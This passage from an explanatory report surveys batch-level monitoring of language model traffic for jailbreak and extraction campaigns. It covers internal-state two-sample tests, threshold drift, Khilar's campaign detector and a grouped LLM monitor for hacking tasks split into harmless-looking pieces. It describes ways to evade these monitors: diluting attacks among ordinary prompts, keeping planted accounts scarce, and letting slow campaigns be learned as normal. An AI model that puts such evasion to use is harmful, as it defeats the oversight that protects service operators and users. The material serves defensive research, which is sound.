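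Another approach is to test traffic in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents a test of whether a model's internal states differ between a batch of incoming prompts and a reference set with no attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the method detected attacks significantly better than standard tests of this kind. It also identifies the internal features that differ, which gives staff a clue about what to look for.

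Attacks can go unnoticed in a batch average when most prompts are ordinary. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2 for attacks. If 10% of a batch of 1,000 prompts are attacks, the batch average is 0.2, about six times the chance variation. If only 1% are attacks, the average is 0.02, which is less than the chance variation. The batch would need about 22,500 prompts for that average to be three times the chance variation, and many attacks may have succeeded by the time that many arrive.

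Larger batches don't help if ordinary traffic is also changing. Khilar set an alarm threshold using early weeks of chat, and the alarm went off in 12% of later weeks with no planted campaign, instead of the intended 1%. Updating the threshold from recent weeks reduced these false alarms, but the detector could then learn to treat a slowly growing campaign as normal. Spammers poisoned filters in a similar way, by sending mail that the filters learned from. A reference set of past traffic has a similar weakness, because it may contain attacks that nobody noticed.

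Khilar then froze the design and ran it on 17 weeks of chat not used to develop it. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When attackers mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version caught 50% to 96%. But the 50 planted accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. In separate tests where planted accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising frequent false alarms. On a service with 100,000 users, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

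The detector also raised false alarms about other coordinated activity. When Khilar had a few harmless accounts run a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. This kind of alarm also doesn't identify the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), for example, describes a system that flags a whole batch of requests as suspicious, so staff still have to work out which ones caused the alarm.

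Brown and colleagues' monitor narrows the search by grouping similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, an LLM reads them together. They tested this on hacking tasks that an attacker had split into harmless-looking pieces. With ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of ordinary conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar refusal rate.

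When there were 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 66% of the harmful conversations and the separate monitor caught 55%. Both refused about 1.5% of ordinary conversations, which would mean about 400 wrongful refusals in a stream of 27,200 ordinary conversations and 272 harmful ones.
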